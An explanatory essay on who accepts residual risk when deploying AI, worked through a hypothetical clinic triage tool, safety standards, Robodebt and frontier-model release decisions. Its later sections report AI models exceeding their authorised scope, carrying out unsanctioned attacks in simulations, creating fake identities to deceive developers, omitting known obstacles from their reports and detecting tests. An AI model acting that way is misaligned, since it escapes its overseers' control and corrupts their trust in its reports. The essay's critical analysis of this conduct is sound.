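| Delay | Nobody uses it until the vendor fixes a known fault |
| Refuse | The network keeps its present arrangement |

A conditional approval depends on someone checking that the conditions are still met. If two nurses fall ill and the wait in the routine queue grows to three days, the network is using the tool outside the conditions of its approval.

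### Residual risk and who accepts it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If nurses catch 80% of the urgent messages that Tool B misses, the residual risk from those messages is 0.2 serious harms a year, or one every five years. Risk acceptance is the formal decision by a named person or body to deploy the system despite the residual risk. Patients still bear that risk, but a signed acceptance shows who judged it worth taking.

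The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts combinations of severity and likelihood into four levels of risk. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules of 2013, the level determined who could accept the risk:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The head of purchasing for the whole service, such as the Army |
| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
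| Medium or low | The manager of the programme |

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) later took over the part of the rules that contained this list. The standard also requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, according to the text that AcqNotes reproduces.

If the network used Tool B for five years, it would expect one serious harm, which could be a death. The standard rates a death that is likely to happen during a system's life as a high risk, so the network's medical director would have to sign, rather than the manager who wants a tool running by spring. The drawback is that a senior official knows less about the details and depends on somebody else's summary.

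Soldiers often both use the equipment and suffer if it fails, so one representative can speak for both interests. In the clinics, nurses use the tool but patients bear most of the harm, so the network would also need a patients' organisation to agree.

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the decision also depends on the device's benefits. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduces the risks, preferably through design rather than warnings. If a residual risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or treat the risk as unacceptable. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the residual risks together, because the risks of missing heart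 attacks, strokes and sepsis, for example, might each be acceptable separately but too high in total.

### Three decision rules

Suppose three patients a year come to serious harm under the network's present arrangement, and the network would spend up to 1,000 hours of nursing time to prevent one such harm. Counting only missed messages, and five minutes for each false alarm, three common rules give these results:

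| | Tool A, nurses catch 80% | Tool A, nurses catch 40% | Tool B, nurses catch 80% | Tool B, nurses catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms a year | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Limit fixed in advance: one serious harm in two years | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Balance: at most 1,000 hours per harm prevented | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Comparison: fewer serious harms than now | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

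#### A limit fixed in advance

A risk limit is hard to adjust to favour a particular system, and people outside the organisation can help set it. Touzet and colleagues suggest such limits for advanced AI but leave the level to policymakers, because no calculation can determine how much risk people should tolerate.

But a limit ignores what happens if the network refuses the system. In the last column, the limit rules out Tool B, even though Tool B would prevent 2.4 of the three serious harms that now occur each year. This is a good reason to set limits on particular wrongs, such as breaking the law or leaving one group of patients worse off, rather than on a total.

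A limit does little if the organisation it binds can rewrite it. In August 2026 OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, after its model Astra came close to a "critical" threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two weeks later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross that threshold. The revision may well have made the rules stricter, since the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Still, OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided what crossing the threshold would require.

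#### A balance of benefit and harm

A case-by-case balance uses more of the evidence, but it can favor deploying a system that injures more people. Suppose Tool A saved the network 5,000 hours of reading and caused one more serious harm a year than the present arrangement. If one serious harm were counted as equal to 1,000 hours, the balance would favor deploying Tool A, even though the injured patient had no say in the exchange.

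A decision that weighs saved hours against injuries is easier to trust if the network sets how many hours offset an injury before it sees the results, because managers see the saved hours more clearly than the injuries.

#### Comparison with the present arrangement

Comparing a new system with the present arrangement is fair to the system because people make mistakes too, but it is a weak test when the present arrangement is poor. In the NOHARM benchmark, even the worst model did better than a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, but that result is little reason to use the model.

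The present arrangement is also seldom the only alternative. With 400 messages each working day, four nurses reading 100 each could clear the queue without any tool. If the network compared Tool B only with a three-day wait, it would not find out whether paying for the nurses was a better use of its money.

A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large decline in safety that builds up through several small ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that even similar test scores mean safety is falling behind if the new model is more capable, because he expects safety to become harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve.

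### What the clinic network decides

The network can apply the three rules in sequence. It first rejects any tool that breaks the law or leaves a group of patients worse off than they are now. It then compares the remaining tools with every realistic alternative, including more nurses, and uses the exchange rate to choose among them.

Tool A fails the first step. It misses 25% of urgent messages from people writing in a second language, while nurses now miss 10%. Suppose Tool B misses 4 of 100 such messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to just under 10%, so B passes, though only narrowly. If four extra nurses would cost more than the network can pay, the reasonable result is to approve Tool B with conditions and start at two clinics:

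- A nurse reads the rest of the queue within a day.
- Every message that contains the words "chest pain" goes to a nurse, whatever its label.
- The vendor gives two weeks' notice of any change to the model.
- The medical director accepts the residual risk in writing, for one year.

The network needs the pilot to find out whether false alarms lead nurses to dismiss correct flags. The network could plant 300 urgent messages among the flagged ones. If nurses dismissed none of them, the dismissal rate would probably be below 1%. Even at 1%, about 10 of Tool B's 990 correct flags would go unanswered and cause roughly one serious harm a year. Adding the harms from missed messages, at a catch rate of 40%, would bring the total to about 1.6 a year, still well below the current three.

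#### Facts that would change the decision

If the vendor fixed Tool A's problem with second-language messages, the choice would depend on the catch rate. The two tools would break even at a rate of about 94%. Below that, B is better because it misses fewer messages and each missed message is more likely to cause harm. Above it, B prevents too little additional harm to justify its extra false alarms. At 95%, handling them would take about 1,240 hours for each serious harm that B prevented, more than the network is willing to spend.

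The second fact is how heavily the network weighs a missed urgent message. At a catch rate of 80%, one miss in 50 leads to serious harm. A network that would spend 1,000 hours to prevent a serious harm therefore counts a miss as 20 hours, or 240 false alarms, far above the break-even figure of 74. If it would spend only 200 hours, a miss counts as 48 false alarms and A is the better choice.

A failure shared across sites could reverse the decision even if the other two facts favour B. No single network can accept, on behalf of 59 others, the risk that a faulty update seriously harms 180 patients. By the military's logic, a higher authority, such as a national health regulator, should make the decision.

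The vendor could greatly reduce the danger by updating five networks first and waiting two weeks before updating the other 55. If the fault would harm three patients per network over three months, about two patients would be harmed before the remaining networks received the update, provided somebody noticed the fault in that time. If the vendor refused, a regulator would have good reason to limit how many networks could use the tool, even though each network might sensibly have approved it.

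### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

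The two weaknesses are worse together. A model that exceeds its instructions does less damage if it reports this honestly, because someone can then correct it. Exceeding instructions was also connected to a useful trait, the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

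Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Both descriptions fit, since OpenAI dropped this version but kept its base model for later ones. The public explanation covers the model's behaviour in tests, but not how many people it might harm or how badly. OpenAI seems to have judged the model against both a fixed standard and its predecessor.

That predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, remained available but was not an especially reassuring standard. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the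 behaviour concerning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's own safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two failings of GPT-6.1, although GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller or measured by a different test. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark, to check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good score less convincing.

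Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less cautious. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI acted against its short-term interest, a day before its annual developer event. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which counts against the suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt. One cautious decision is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were short of money or falling behind.

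### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The same ability can help a defender repair a flaw or an attacker exploit it, so the harm depends on who gets the model first.

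Outside evidence partly supported Anthropic's reasoning. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other developers stayed on the trend, defenders would have had roughly seven months before similar models became common. That is long enough to repair much of the most important software, but many small organisations would not have been in the programme.

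In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from limiting who could use such models to limiting what people could do with them. This lets far more people benefit, but it relies on the safeguards detecting dangerous requests.

Limited releases have since become common. The US government asked OpenAI in June to approve customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026), and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so they could fix weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable hacking configurations to vetted users. Limiting users makes sense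 for a model that strangers could misuse, but it would do nothing about Tool A's missed emergencies, because the clinics that cause the harm are honest customers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a serious objection does not reach the decision-makers, or reaches them and has no effect. From 2015 the government automatically compared tax and welfare records to claim back benefits. The tax records often showed only a person's annual income, so the system spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight.

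Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the $26,000 total over the whole year would make it look as if the person had earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming to earn nothing. The government then expected people to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the launch, that this use of averaging did not comply with the law. The Cabinet approved the scheme without being told that the law would have to change. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the government neither appealed nor applied the reasoning to other cases. In 2018, outside lawyers also questioned the scheme's legality, but the department left their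 advice as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging only in late 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and the Commission heard evidence about suicides.

A better assessment of the consequences would probably have helped, but the officials already had sufficient reason to stop, because no saving could justify collecting debts that people did not owe. The decision called for a fixed limit rather than a weighing of savings against harms. The lawyers could give advice but could not block the launch. Sending the decision to the highest authority also failed as a safeguard, because the summary sent there left out the main objection. The clinic network should require that the reviewer's unedited objections go to the medical director and that the director answer each one in writing.

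### How an assessment loses its force

An assessment has the least influence when it comes after the real decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises US state leaders who work out how to introduce AI before asking whether to use it at all. If the clinic network signs a three-year contract and moves two nurses to other work before the assessment, rejecting the tool means paying a penalty and finding new staff. The evidence against the tool would be the same, but the managers would probably demand much more before rejecting it.

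For the most capable models, an assessment before release can still come too late. OpenAI recognises that a misaligned model can cause harm during internal development as well as after release. After a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before OpenAI's staff used it. This is an improvement on a check at release, which would miss what the model did inside the company.

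Narrow classification can prevent an assessment, as with the hiring tools that US agencies may treat as not high-impact. An assessment that does take place can still miss a risk if its question is too narrow. If the clinic network asks only whether Tool B labels messages accurately, the reviewer can correctly answer yes without learning that the managers plan to cut the staff who read the routine queue.

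Waivers are sometimes necessary, such as during an epidemic, when the network might reasonably start using a tool before the pilot is finished. But a waiver without an end date, which the Department of Homeland Security's directive allows, can let an emergency measure become routine. Each waiver should expire on a stated day, and someone other than the requester should have to approve any extension.

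### When to reopen the decision

A risk acceptance covers a particular version of a system in a particular setting. The US military standard counts mishap reports, user feedback and experience with similar systems as grounds for revising the risk estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two such reasons why the company reconsidered its pace of development in 2026: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical threshold.

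The clinic network should choose its triggers before it starts, since every warning looks easier to explain away once people depend on the tool.

| Event | Trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The new version misses more than 20 of the network's 1,000 private test messages |
| Nurses become busier or fewer | The catch rate falls below 60%, or the routine queue takes more than a day |
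| False alarms wear nurses down | Nurses dismiss more than 1% of planted urgent messages that carry a flag |
| The patients change | The network opens a clinic or starts to accept messages in another language |
| Another customer finds a fault | Any report of urgent messages with the label "routine" after an update |
| A patient comes to serious harm | Every case |

The first figure comes from the earlier cost comparison, in which Tool B lost its advantage at 21 missed urgent messages.

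A single serious harm should start a review but would not prove that the estimate was wrong. If missed messages cause an average of 0.2 serious harms a year and the harms are independent, the chance of at least one in any year is 18%, and the chance of two or more is under 2%. A second case in the same year would be a strong sign that the rate had risen or that the original estimate was too low.

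The network also needs a plan for the days the review takes. It could return to the previous version of the tool if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise it would have to switch the tool off and find four nurses to read every message.
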